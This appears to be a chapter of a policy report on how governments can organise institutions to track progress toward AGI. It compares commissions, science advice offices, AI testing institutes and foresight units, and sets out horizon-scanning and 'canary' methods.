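On 3 December the Super Intelligence Force met companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September on how AI developers should check their own systems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to create an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline. The task force will have about twelve days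 left by then, which is little time to check whether the companies have kept their promises.

Critics in Congress have questioned whether a temporary group can achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would bring concrete protections or just good publicity. It is too early to judge the results. The task force has already obtained commitments with specific dates, which is more than many commissions manage in their first two months, but these commitments are not legally binding.

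The larger problem for a government planning for AGI is that the task force's reported remit covers only present and near-term dangers and how to report them. It does not include tracking the breadth of AI's cognitive abilities, comparing predicted arrival dates for AGI or working out which decisions have long lead times. The task force could still help with all three if its reporting system survives, because a record of incidents would show what AI systems are starting to do without permission.

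### International panels and single authors

A country that can't assemble enough experts can use an international panel. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments agreed to commission the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. The report assesses the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily accept the same account of the facts.

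The first full report appeared in January 2025. AI then changed so quickly that the writers published two shorter updates that year, one in October on capabilities and risks and another in November on safeguards. The second full report followed in February 2026. An expert panel can evidently publish more than once a year if it limits each update to a few subjects. The panel still depends heavily on published research and on what companies choose to disclose, because it cannot force a developer to show it an unreleased model.

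The United Nations has more members but works more slowly. The General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. The panel must summarize the evidence each year, starting with a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Its summaries are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so each government still has to decide what the evidence means for its own schools, power lines and benefits.

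RAND Europe has proposed a much smaller arrangement for the European Union, in which one author would report on AGI to the heads of government in the European Council. Enrico Letta's 2024 report on the EU's single market is a precedent. One author can write quickly and produce a coherent argument, and heads of government may read the report because they asked for it. But nobody can outvote a single author, who may settle on one arrival date and play down the others. The Council could reduce this risk by asking reviewers who expect AGI early, who expect it late and who are sceptical of it to publish signed comments alongside the report.

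### The clauses a charter needs

A charter sets out what a body must do and what it may demand. Legislators tend to argue most about who will sit on the body, but a well-chosen group can still fail if its charter leaves out any of six clauses.

A commission's charter should ask a question its members can answer, using the government's written definition of human-level AI. It could ask, for example, "Which AI systems meet the standard in each domain, how has this changed since the last report, and which decisions can no longer wait?" If the question is vague, members will interpret it through what they already know. The US-China commission saw AGI through its work on China, and the Section 1535 committee has to study AGI without knowing which version Congress meant. Asking too many questions also causes trouble, because a body that must cover the water supply, civil liberties and the cost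 of regulation in 120 days will probably have to treat most of them thinly.

**Access to data.** Members need a right to see developers' test results and incident reports, including for models not yet on sale, and to obtain records from other departments. Otherwise, they have to rely on what companies tell them. Kupor seems to recognise the problem. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that he said of companies' safety claims, "We're not just going to sit around and wait," and discussed outside audits that officials could verify.

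Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that even honest companies can mislead a task force if they choose what to measure. He expects companies left to themselves to focus on whether AI can develop itself, what cyber and weapons-related abilities it has, and how controllable it is. Security agencies might care more about whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups about whether it leaks personal data. Nguyen proposes that a national laboratory help set the security measures and that civil society groups nominate an organisation to speak for the public.

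Companies can reasonably object to handing over everything, because test results can contain trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. The charter can address this by limiting who sees the material, requiring secure storage and forbidding its use for other purposes. If the government lacks the power to demand data from companies, the legislature has to pass a law granting it, because a charter alone cannot.

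**Independence.** The people who understand the most advanced AI often work for the companies that sell it, or own shares in them. For example, when AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reviewed the new line-up of the President's council of science advisers, it found only one university scientist among the members. The others included Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Both companies have signed the White House Accord, and the task force has now asked this council to report on how well AI developers control their models. The White House said it would add more members, so the balance may have changed.

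A general promise of diverse membership will not prevent this. The White House order that set up the council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, requires members with "diverse perspectives and expertise" but leaves the choice to the President. The law behind another American advisory committee on AI, published on GovInfo, is a little stronger. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to seek and consider nominations from Congress, industry, charities, scientists, the military and the police, among others, though the Secretary can still reject them all.

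A firmer clause would let several institutions appoint members, require each member to publish their financial interests, and limit people with a stake in AI companies to a minority of votes. Company experts could still give evidence. The body should also have the right to publish without a minister's approval.

**The reporting interval.** Suppose a body reports once a year and stops collecting evidence three months before publication. By the time its next report appears, the newest evidence in the last one will be 15 months old. Short quarterly updates, each written in a month, would reduce that to four months, and they need only cover what has changed. The charter should also allow a special report within, say, two weeks of a serious incident or an unexpected jump in test scores.

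**A duty to reply.** Governments can ignore a commission's recommendations. The charter should require ministers to answer each one in public within 90 days, give reasons for any they reject, and name an official and a date for those they accept. Similarly, under British climate law, an independent committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must respond by a fixed date. A reply doesn't guarantee action, but it lets a legislature see who decided against the advice and why. Section 1535 has no such requirement, so the Pentagon can comply by sending Congress a report.

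A body's charter can set an end date and schedule a review six months before it, at which the legislature decides whether to renew the mandate, change it or close the body. Without an end date, a body can outlive its usefulness because its members keep answering a question that has changed. To prevent its knowledge from being lost if it closes, the charter should also specify who will receive its data, its forecasts and the list of recommendations that the government has accepted but not yet carried out.

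## Permanent offices for science advice, foresight and testing

A permanent office keeps its staff and records, so it can keep tracking AI after a commission has reported and closed. Science advisers who work beside a president or prime minister can bring up AI whenever a decision depends on it. Foresight staff can repeat the same scan every year and train other officials to use the results. Testing offices employ engineers who examine AI models directly, which part-time commissioners cannot do. But a permanent office can work for decades with little effect, and governments have closed or sidelined several.

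### The White House science office

The US Congress set up the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the President on science and the research budget. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal departments coordinate their research. Outside experts advise the President through a separate council, which is due to report on AI risks.

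In May 2016 the National Science and Technology Council formed a subcommittee on AI, with members from 20 departments and agencies and seven White House offices. Five months later the subcommittee published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It defined general AI as a future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks", which is stricter than a definition that covers only most tasks. The subcommittee agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years, and a footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away.

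The council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified, which were to deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund research on the larger ones. This is a good argument for measures that help in any future, but a weaker one for measures with long lead times, such as a new benefits computer system, because the right year to start them depends on when AGI arrives.

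The council knew its dates might be wrong. It cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. So it also asked AI researchers what milestones would show that general AI was getting close, and their answers fell into three groups:

- A single system handles broader and less structured tasks. One example was a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person.
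- A single method does work that used to need several different methods.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem. They most often named transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

The council recommended that its subcommittee watch for such milestones, update the list as expert opinion changed and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to monitor AI in other countries, and it wanted companies to warn officials when a milestone was likely soon. It noted that all this would become harder if competition made companies more secretive.

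### Whether anyone watched for the milestones

The subcommittee formally kept the task. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Garris from when he was its co-chair, lists seven functions, including telling federal officials how AI was developing in government and the private sector. The slides give the subcommittee's original term as May 2016 to July 2017. By 2018 the government had "recently reconstituted" the subcommittee, according to NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, and had created a more senior Select Committee on AI.

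Most of the recorded work since then concerns research funding and coordination. The National Science and Technology Council chartered the Select Committee to make federal AI research more effective and productive. According to the Council's *AI Select Committee Update Report* (2018), the committee's members met in late 2018 and discussed research priorities, data for researchers, workforce training and how to track the government's research plan. The Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) still describes the subcommittee as watching for "important technology milestones", but the report itself is a list of agency projects under nine research priorities.

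The subcommittee did get some things done. For example, NIST, the federal standards institute, told Congress that the subcommittee had created a government-wide coordinator for AI standards. But the subcommittee does not seem to have published an updated list of milestones. It may have briefed officials privately, since the 2016 recommendation asked it only to consider reporting to the public, but outsiders cannot check this.

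The subcommittee would have had plenty to report. Language models can now translate between many pairs of languages and write Russian verse without separate training for each task, which arguably meets the council's example of transfer learning. The most likely reason for the silence is that research coordination came with budgets and deadlines, while the recommendation to watch for milestones assigned the job to the subcommittee as a whole, with no reporting dates and no official in charge.

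### The UK Government Office for Science

The Government Office for Science, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, supports foresight across the British civil service. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) describes how the office ran this work jointly with the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. After a 2013 review, the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, became responsible for this work. Every department did some scanning of its own, and the central team provided training, coaching and a network for officials to share their findings.

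The government says that the office's 2006 study of infectious diseases led to investment in new ways of diagnosing them, and that its 2014 study of internet-connected devices led to £35 million for new technology. These are the government's own claims, and ministers might have spent some of the money anyway. The same article describes a two-day event at which over 100 civil servants and outside experts worked on productivity. One of their ideas was a data service to match jobs with people's education and experience. The organisers thought none of the ideas was likely to become policy in that form, but they hoped the exercise would at least make policymakers question their assumptions.

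An office in this position can reach every department and quickly get a paper to the most senior civil servants, but it can't easily criticise the ministers it serves. It also relies on other people's measurements of AI, so a government that wants to check a developer's claims needs a testing office as well.

### Offices that test AI models

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart employ specialists to examine AI models, often before release. The American office, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), its scientists study unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. That gives them evidence that neither a commission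 nor a science adviser would normally see.

The US centre is small. It received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer, put the British budget at almost six times the US centre's and the British staff at more than three times the size. The Associated Press and Transformer may have used different budget years.

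If one tester costs $400,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads (an invented figure), $10 million pays for 25 testers. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million, enough for 50. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, enough for 250. Companies can easily outbid the government for testers. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told Congress that the centre needs to bring in talented specialists for temporary "tours of duty".

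Neither institute can block the release of a model. Transformer reported that nobody in the US government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to act on the American centre's advice. The centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration restricted the model's export, and the centre's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but presidential advisers and business leaders had more influence on the decision. The British institute seems to have more influence because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI and its staff work closely with the national cyber security agency.

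Transformer also compared the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models. The documents listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The comparison is an imperfect measure of skill, since the American testers may have reported problems that the companies did not publish.

The US centre's other weakness is political control. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. He had worked for Anthropic, which was the reason for his removal according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

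By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that staff closer to the President could gain money and attention. Both could be right, in which case the centre would have more influence over decisions but the public would have less reason to trust its results.

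Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish by putting it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill in June. If the law only guaranteed the centre's existence, the President could still choose its director and withhold its reports, so the bill would also need to protect their publication.

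Access to a model does not guarantee a good test either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an AI agent booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, which testers will miss unless they look at every step.

### The US Congress's lost office

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that legislators would have their own experts on technology and not have to rely on the President's advisers or on companies. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office. It had about 140 permanent staff shortly before it closed and cost about $22 million a year. Its analysts usually set out several policy options with the likely effects of each and left the choice to Congress.

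Congress closed the office in 1995 by ending its funding, despite the office's balanced board and good reputation. Republicans had won both chambers the year before after promising to cut government spending. They wanted to show that they would reduce Congress's own budget too, and they saw the office as an easy cut. Critics said its studies often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform and that other congressional agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also thought the office was biased, partly because of its sceptical reports on missile defence. Its defenders replied that it cost very little and had helped Congress avoid expensive mistakes.

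No single body replaced it. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions. GAO, the federal audit office, began assessing technologies in 2002. In 2018 it opened a Center for Strategic Foresight with eight outside fellows, according to the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a set of case studies written for the UK Government Office for Science. GAO set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the old office by funding it.

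### Foresight offices in Singapore and Finland

Singapore's foresight work began in its defence ministry, which used scenarios in the 1980s and opened an office for them in 1991. The government moved this office to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995 and in 2010 created the Centre for Strategic Futures, which is now part of the Prime Minister's strategy group. The School of International Futures reports that the centre takes on near-term projects as well as distant ones, so that departments keep finding it useful. In 2010 the government also gave a finance ministry unit the job of building foresight into budgets, and the head of the civil service led a network of senior officials. The civil service college teaches foresight, and officials who are good at it have a better chance of promotion.

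One very senior official championed all this for years, and the same party has governed Singapore since before independence. The centre's longevity is therefore weak evidence that a similar office elsewhere would survive a hostile new government.

Finland does part of its foresight work in parliament. Legislators created the Committee for the Future as a temporary body in 1993, during a deep economic crisis, and made it permanent in 2001. The government must produce a report on the future each parliamentary term. The committee approves the report and uses it to signal priorities for the next government. Ministries must also write their own futures reviews. Sitra, a public think tank with its own money, reports to parliament and funds research. People in the system disagree about how much these bodies compete or duplicate one another's work.

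The Finnish arrangement has a clear advantage for AGI planning because members of several parties study the same report, so a new government will probably include people who already know which decisions have long lead times. But a report written once a term will be out of date long before the next one, so the committee would need shorter updates in between.

### What decides whether anyone uses foresight

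The School of International Futures' case studies suggest that foresight gets used when senior people ask for it. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, has outlasted several governments. A committee of deputy ministers, the top civil servants in each department, guides its work. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, sits on the committee and helps bring the findings into policy.

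A legal duty achieves little without that demand. In 1974 the US House of Representatives required nearly all of its standing committees to make forecasts in their fields. The rule still exists, but committees have very rarely followed it. New Zealand is trying a more specific duty, which since 2020 has required each department head to publish a briefing on long-term trends, risks and opportunities every three years. But the law does not define "long-term", so a cautious department could avoid AGI.

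Officials have a more practical reason to read foresight work when they need it for financial projections or required plans. New Zealand's transport ministry uses foresight in the long-term plans it must write by law, and the country's Treasury must project public finances at least 40 years ahead. If the Treasury used AGI forecasts in those projections, it would have to state its assumptions about future tax and employment.

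Foresight units also need readers who understand what they produce. The Canadian unit and its predecessor trained 150 new civil servants in one programme and 80 in another. Some of them will eventually run departments, so the benefits of the training may not appear for a decade or more.

Foresight work is hard to sustain because new governments often drop their predecessors' plans. New Zealand opened a Commission for the Future in 1977 and disbanded it in 1982, and a foresight unit in Canada's health department lasted only from 2006 to 2009. In 2018 a new Malaysian government ended its predecessor's national vision for 2050. A study by Malaysia's Academy of Sciences that also looked ahead to 2050 survived and became a basis for the country's science policy up to 2030, probably because nobody saw it as the previous prime minister's project.

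This evidence has limits. The School of International Futures promotes and teaches foresight, the Government Office for Science practises it, and they chose several countries because foresight was already strong there. The case studies contain no budgets or staff numbers, so a government can't use them to compare costs. Policy Horizons Canada judges its influence by the demand for its work and by whether users say they value it. These methods measure popularity, and a popular unit may not improve decisions.

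A government that sets up a foresight unit cannot assume its work will shape policy. Jennings's *Foresight in the Public Sector* reports on a 2017 meeting at which Joseph Greenblott, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency's foresight programme, described its history. The agency had been doing foresight since the 1980s but had never managed to make it part of its planning and management, though individual studies may have had some influence.

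Greenblott's team interviewed people at 19 federal agencies and two private organisations, looking for a model to copy. None had fully built foresight into its daily operations. Most had only a few people doing it, and the most effective units were near the top of the organisation but stayed out of day-to-day decisions. An agency can keep producing foresight reports for decades because they cost little and nobody has to respond to them. One remedy would be to require each department to state in its yearly budget request which findings it used, which it rejected and why.

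Joseph Cyrulik, a CIA analyst, told the same meeting that politicians listen to advice most carefully when they are newly elected and grow more sure of themselves later. His team writes papers of three to five pages because its readers are busy. A foresight office could prepare a paper of that length on AGI before each election and deliver it in the new government's first weeks.

### Comparing the options

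The ratings below are judgements based on the cases in this section and the last one. *Technical access* means the ability to examine AI systems or unpublished data about them, and *authority* means the power to make somebody act.

| Criterion | Commission | Advisory office | Testing institute | Parliamentary office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical access | Low, unless its charter grants it | Low; uses published work and briefings | High while developers cooperate or the law compels them | Low to medium; legislators can call witnesses |
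| Independence | Varies with who appoints the members | Low; works for the government of the day | Medium; low if ministers control publication | High from ministers, lower from party leaders |
| Speed | Months or years | Days for a briefing | Days or weeks for a test | Months for a full study |
| Durability | Low; usually closes after reporting | Medium; a new leader can ignore it | Low without a law, medium with one | Medium; a new majority can end its funding |
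| Authority | Low; recommends only | Medium; advice reaches decision-makers directly | Low, unless the law ties action to its findings | Medium; legislators can question ministers and change laws |
| Public legitimacy | High with balanced members and open hearings | Low; gives much of its advice in private | High if it publishes results, low if it does not | High; answers to elected members of several parties |

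No column is strong on every row, so most governments will need at least two of these bodies, chosen to cover each other's weaknesses.

A country where companies build the most advanced AI should put a testing institute first, because its government can pass laws that bind those companies. The institute needs a statutory right to see models before release and to publish at least a summary of each result. The legislature should also have its own technical staff, so that legislators still have an independent account of what the models can do if a president silences the institute.

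Most of the models Britain's institute tests come from American companies, so it depends on their goodwill, and a company could withdraw access after a damaging report. A government in this position should still test models, because companies may value help finding weaknesses, but it also needs a strong advisory office that can keep working if it loses access.

Small states would find it hard to staff a testing institute the size of Britain's. They could put a handful of foresight officials in the prime minister's or finance minister's office, have a parliamentary committee review their work, and get technical evidence from abroad, including from the International AI Safety Report. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures helps governments prepare for possible developments. A small state might also second two or three engineers to another country's institute in return for a share of its findings.

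In countries where governments change often, the legislature or a national academy may be the safest place to keep records and forecasts. A commission is still useful when the public needs to hear an argument or a government has to settle a single question, such as how to define AGI.

### The case against a new body

A government may not need a new body. An existing science office already has staff, security clearances and contacts in every department, while a new one may spend its first year or two hiring. New bodies also compete with old ones for the same few specialists, and when their mandates overlap, each may assume that another is watching. A statistics agency could track AI's use and its effects on employment, and an audit office could check whether departments have planned for their lead times. A telecoms or cyber security regulator may already employ people who can test software.

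The main objection is that an existing office may accept the task and then neglect it. The White House subcommittee had the right members, a written instruction to watch for milestones and years to follow it, but seems to have neglected it in favor of coordinating research. A separate body with only one job can't neglect it as easily without anyone noticing. The case for a separate body is strongest for testing, which needs specialist staff and secure computers that most departments don't have. It is weaker for foresight, which a few people in an existing office can do if someone senior wants it done.

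A government that is unsure whether it needs a separate body could give the task to an existing office for a year. It should name one responsible official, set aside money the office can't spend on anything else, and fix two dates for public updates. If the updates come late or contain nothing new, the government will have a good reason to build a separate body, and it will have lost only a year.

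## Running a horizon scan for signs of broader AI ability

Whichever office runs the scan needs a routine for noticing when AI systems start to do kinds of thinking they could not do before. Official projections cover what governments already measure, such as population and economic growth. As Civil Service Quarterly points out, a horizon scan should also cover important matters that nobody has reliable numbers for. For example, the first sign that an AI system can retain what it learns may be an engineer's remark at a conference, months before anyone designs a test for that ability.

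*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of scanning. In exploratory scanning, people search widely for the first signs of something new. In issue-centred scanning, they look for further signs that confirm or contradict something they are already watching. A government needs both for AI. It can use issue-centred scanning to follow each domain in its definition of AGI, and exploratory scanning may reveal an ability that nobody thought to list.

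### Setting the question and the period

*The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024), a manual for British civil servants, tells them to agree on a question before they start. If they ask only about the future of the car, they may miss changes in how people travel. But Wintle and colleagues report that the US Forest Service tried a pilot scan on "natural resources and the environment", found the topic too broad and narrowed it to forests.

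"Developments in AI" would be too broad for the same reason. A planning body could instead ask, "What new evidence is there that an AI system can do, or may soon be able to do, a kind of thinking that AI has so far done worse than a university graduate?"

The toolkit recommends looking 10 or 20 years ahead, or further. For AI, the body could look for signs relevant to the next two years, which matter most to regulators and testers, and signs relevant to the next ten, which also matter to officials planning power lines.

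### Choosing people and sources

The toolkit suggests starting with no more than ten scanners from different backgrounds. For AI, they might include a psychologist, a teacher and a benefits manager as well as engineers, because each will notice different things. A department without experienced scanners can hire help. Britain's environment department commissioned the firm Andthen in 2024–2025 as part of a plan to build its own scanning capability, according to *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025).

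The scanners then divide the sources between them.

| Source | What officials may learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | A new method, before any product uses it | Companies may keep their best methods secret |
| System cards, which developers publish to describe a model and its tests | What the model can do at release, and where it fails | The developer chooses what to include |
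| Incident reports | What AI systems have done without permission | Many incidents may go unreported |
| Patents | Which inventions a company wants to protect | Applications usually stay secret for 18 months |
| Job advertisements | Which work companies are expanding or no longer hiring for | Companies change their hiring for many reasons |
| Chip orders and data-centre permits | How much computing power developers plan to use | Spending does not prove ability |
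| Interviews | Failures and surprises that nobody has written up | People may repeat rumours or protect their employers |

A body can begin with only a few interviews, because the toolkit says that the first 12 to 15 inside an organisation typically bring out most of the strategic issues. It also recommends sources in other languages. These matter for AI because a scanner who reads only English will miss much of the discussion in China.

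### Writing and scoring the entries

Each scanner writes one short entry a week, usually a page, so ten scanners will produce 60 entries in six weeks. The toolkit suggests choosing perhaps four to eight drivers of change from these entries for the report. Its scanning template has spaces for the topic, date, author, description, sources and keywords. The scanner also scores the likely impact and the certainty of the outcome from 1 to 5, and says when the effects might arrive.

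A body watching AI should add the domain of thinking, the exact model and whether anyone outside the company has confirmed the claim. It should also score novelty and credibility. An invented entry might look like this:

- **Topic:** An AI agent at a delivery company remembered a customer's special instructions for six weeks without anyone entering them again.
- **Domain:** Long-term memory storage.
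- **Source:** A conference talk by one of the company's engineers.
- **Scores:** Novelty 4, impact 4, credibility 2.
- **Next check:** Ask a testing institute to try the same task with a new set of instructions.

The body should rank entries by novelty and impact, and use credibility to decide which ones need checking before anyone acts on them. Adding up all three scores would put early signs at a disadvantage, because they rarely have good evidence. This entry totals 10, while a well-documented improvement on a familiar coding test might get 2 for novelty, 4 for impact and 5 for credibility, a total of 11.

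### Discussing and voting in rounds

Conservation scientists have published a horizon scan every year since 2009, with enough detail for others to copy their method. They use a version of the Delphi technique, in which people give their judgements anonymously, discuss them and then judge again. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) describes the latest round, in which 26 participants consulted about 700 people and each submitted two to five issues.

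| Stage | Issues |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 96 |
| Scored in the first round, after the organisers removed six and merged two pairs | 88 |
| Discussed at the workshop | 35 |
| Published | 15 |

About 16 percent of the submitted issues were kept. Wintle and colleagues put the usual share at 10 to 30 percent, though an Antarctic scan kept only 80 of about 1,000 proposed research questions.

In the first round of the conservation scan, each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. The organisers gave participants the list in one of three orders so that the same issues did not always come last, when scorers were tired. They converted each person's scores into ranks so that a generous scorer had no more influence than a harsh one.

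They also asked participants which issues they had already heard of. An issue familiar to more than 55 percent of participants was normally ruled out, although participants could argue for keeping it. Three issues passed that threshold. A government should be careful with this rule, because officials need to know if, for example, memory in AI systems suddenly improves, even though the topic is familiar. It can move well-known topics to the issue-centred scan instead of dropping them.

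Before the workshop, each participant studied four or five issues that other people had submitted, so each issue had at least three readers on average. Wintle and colleagues say organisers usually give issues to people who are not experts in them, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions. Experts can add what they know during the discussion. Participants then scored the issues again, and the 15 with the best median ranks made the final list.

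Using the median rank prevents one hostile scorer from keeping an issue off the list, but it can hide the views of an informed minority. If five people rank an issue 1st, 2nd, 20th, 25th and 30th, its median rank is 20 and it may not make the list. The two people who ranked it highest might be the only memory specialists among them. A body watching AI should therefore publish a short second list of the issues on which scorers disagreed most.

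### Publishing the scan

Wintle and colleagues suggest that a busy policymaker can consider perhaps 15 to 20 half-page summaries. Each summary should explain what has changed, how good the evidence is and which decisions it could affect. The Antarctic organisers published all of the roughly 1,000 questions submitted to them. If an AI scan published its rejected entries too, outsiders could check later whether anything important had been left out.

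Some entries should stay confidential, since a description of a new way to misuse an AI system could help someone try it. The conservation organisers dropped one issue from their 2026 scan because it raised ethical concerns.

### Finding the abilities that unlock others

A scan produces a list of abilities but doesn't show which ones matter most for further progress. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a method for identifying these. Experts map which abilities depend on which others, then use the ones that many others depend on as warning signs.

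The organisers start by collecting milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly for the steps to human-level AI, because few of them study that question. Researchers can say more about where the methods they use every day fall short, and psychologists can say which human abilities they think machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone, so "it forgets last week's work" becomes "it remembers last week's work".

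Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from one ability to another means that progress on the first makes further progress on the second possible. The experts can draw separate maps and then combine them in a discussion, or draw one map together and vote on any arrows they disagree about.

Finally, they look for abilities with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks, which are abilities that an important later ability requires. Either can serve as a canary.

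This invented map covers six abilities that an AI system might need in a benefits office.

| Ability | Abilities it helps unlock directly | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering past work | Learning from corrections; revising old conclusions; managing long projects | 3 |
| Learning from corrections | Running a caseload alone | 1 |
| Revising old conclusions | Managing long projects | 1 |
| Managing long projects | Running a caseload alone | 1 |
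| Understanding what people leave unsaid | Running a caseload alone | 1 |
| Running a caseload alone | None on this map | 0 |

Remembering past work is the canary, a possible early warning, because it has the most outgoing arrows. If a system suddenly became good at it, officials should expect progress on the three abilities that depend on it and start checking for them. Understanding what people leave unsaid has only one arrow, but it could be the last obstacle. An AI might master everything else and still mishandle a claimant who is too embarrassed to mention a debt, so officials should watch this ability too.

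The result depends heavily on which arrows the group draws. Suppose an expert argues that an AI can manage long projects by keeping written notes, and can revise old conclusions by rereading the case file. If the group agrees, two of the seven arrows disappear, and remembering past work ties with four other abilities. The group should record who disputed each arrow and why, and check whether it would still choose the same canary without the doubtful arrows.

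Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with human-level AI, which they defined as performing like an average adult on the main mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science and neuroscience, and suggested three canaries:

- forming abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine
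- flexible memory, which would help a system keep learning and update what it knows
- reasoning about things it cannot see, such as another person's intentions

They drew the map themselves, without a panel of experts, and call it "far from definitive". Later results show that the map is hard to use. On it, both mathematical reasoning and flexible memory depend on the first canary. Yet on the ten-domain scale, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. Perhaps it had acquired the first canary and memory needed something more, or perhaps it had learned mathematics by another route. An official can't easily tell which, because nobody can observe an abstract representation as directly as a correct answer, so a government should prefer canaries it can test from the outside.

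Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge other difficulties. A wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research, and a good one could help developers decide what to build next. Progress after a canary could also be too fast to leave much time to prepare. They still think a structured map is better than the private guesses officials would otherwise rely on. They recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, since watching a few unnecessary ones does less harm than missing an important one. A low threshold is reasonable as long as a canary leads only to closer monitoring, but a government should demand stronger evidence before it spends heavily or restricts a technology.

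### Whether scans find what matters

Few organisers in any field have checked how accurate their scans were, and the best evidence comes from conservation. *Ten Years On* reviewed the 15 topics that the first annual conservation scan had identified in 2009.

| What happened over the decade | Topics |
|---|---|
| Appeared to have widespread effects | 5 |
| Had moderate effects | 6 |
| Had low effects | 1 |
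| Had not emerged | 3 |

Eleven of the 15 topics therefore had at least moderate effects. The scan also included topics that many people in the field had not heard of. Wintle and colleagues report that when researchers questioned 12 conservation organisations in 2010, 77 percent had not heard of microplastic pollution as an issue and 54 percent had not heard of synthetic meat. Both topics later became important.

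This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The scan's organisers judged their own work, and 15 topics is a small number. They followed only the topics on the final list, so nobody knows whether the rejected ones did any worse, or how many important developments the panel never considered. Including a topic that fails to emerge isn't always a mistake. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) gives the example of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements partly averted, and describes the aim of scanning as preparedness rather than accuracy.

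Sutherland and colleagues looked back at the issues from their 2016 scan and found that one of them, artificial superintelligence, had developed rapidly. The White House council had played down long-term worries about it that same year. The conservation panel had no special expertise in AI, so its success is a reason to include outsiders in a scan, though one correct warning doesn't establish that such panels are reliable.

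It is harder to show that scans change policy. Wintle and colleagues say that nobody has tested this, partly because governments rarely record where an idea came from. But a scan did change policy in Australia. The government there uses an online system called IBIS to collect reports of animal and plant diseases, and registered experts pick out the important ones. The system found a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Other failed farms were also selling their equipment abroad, so Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The warning worked because it identified a specific danger that an existing agency could deal with.

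### Using AI to do the scanning

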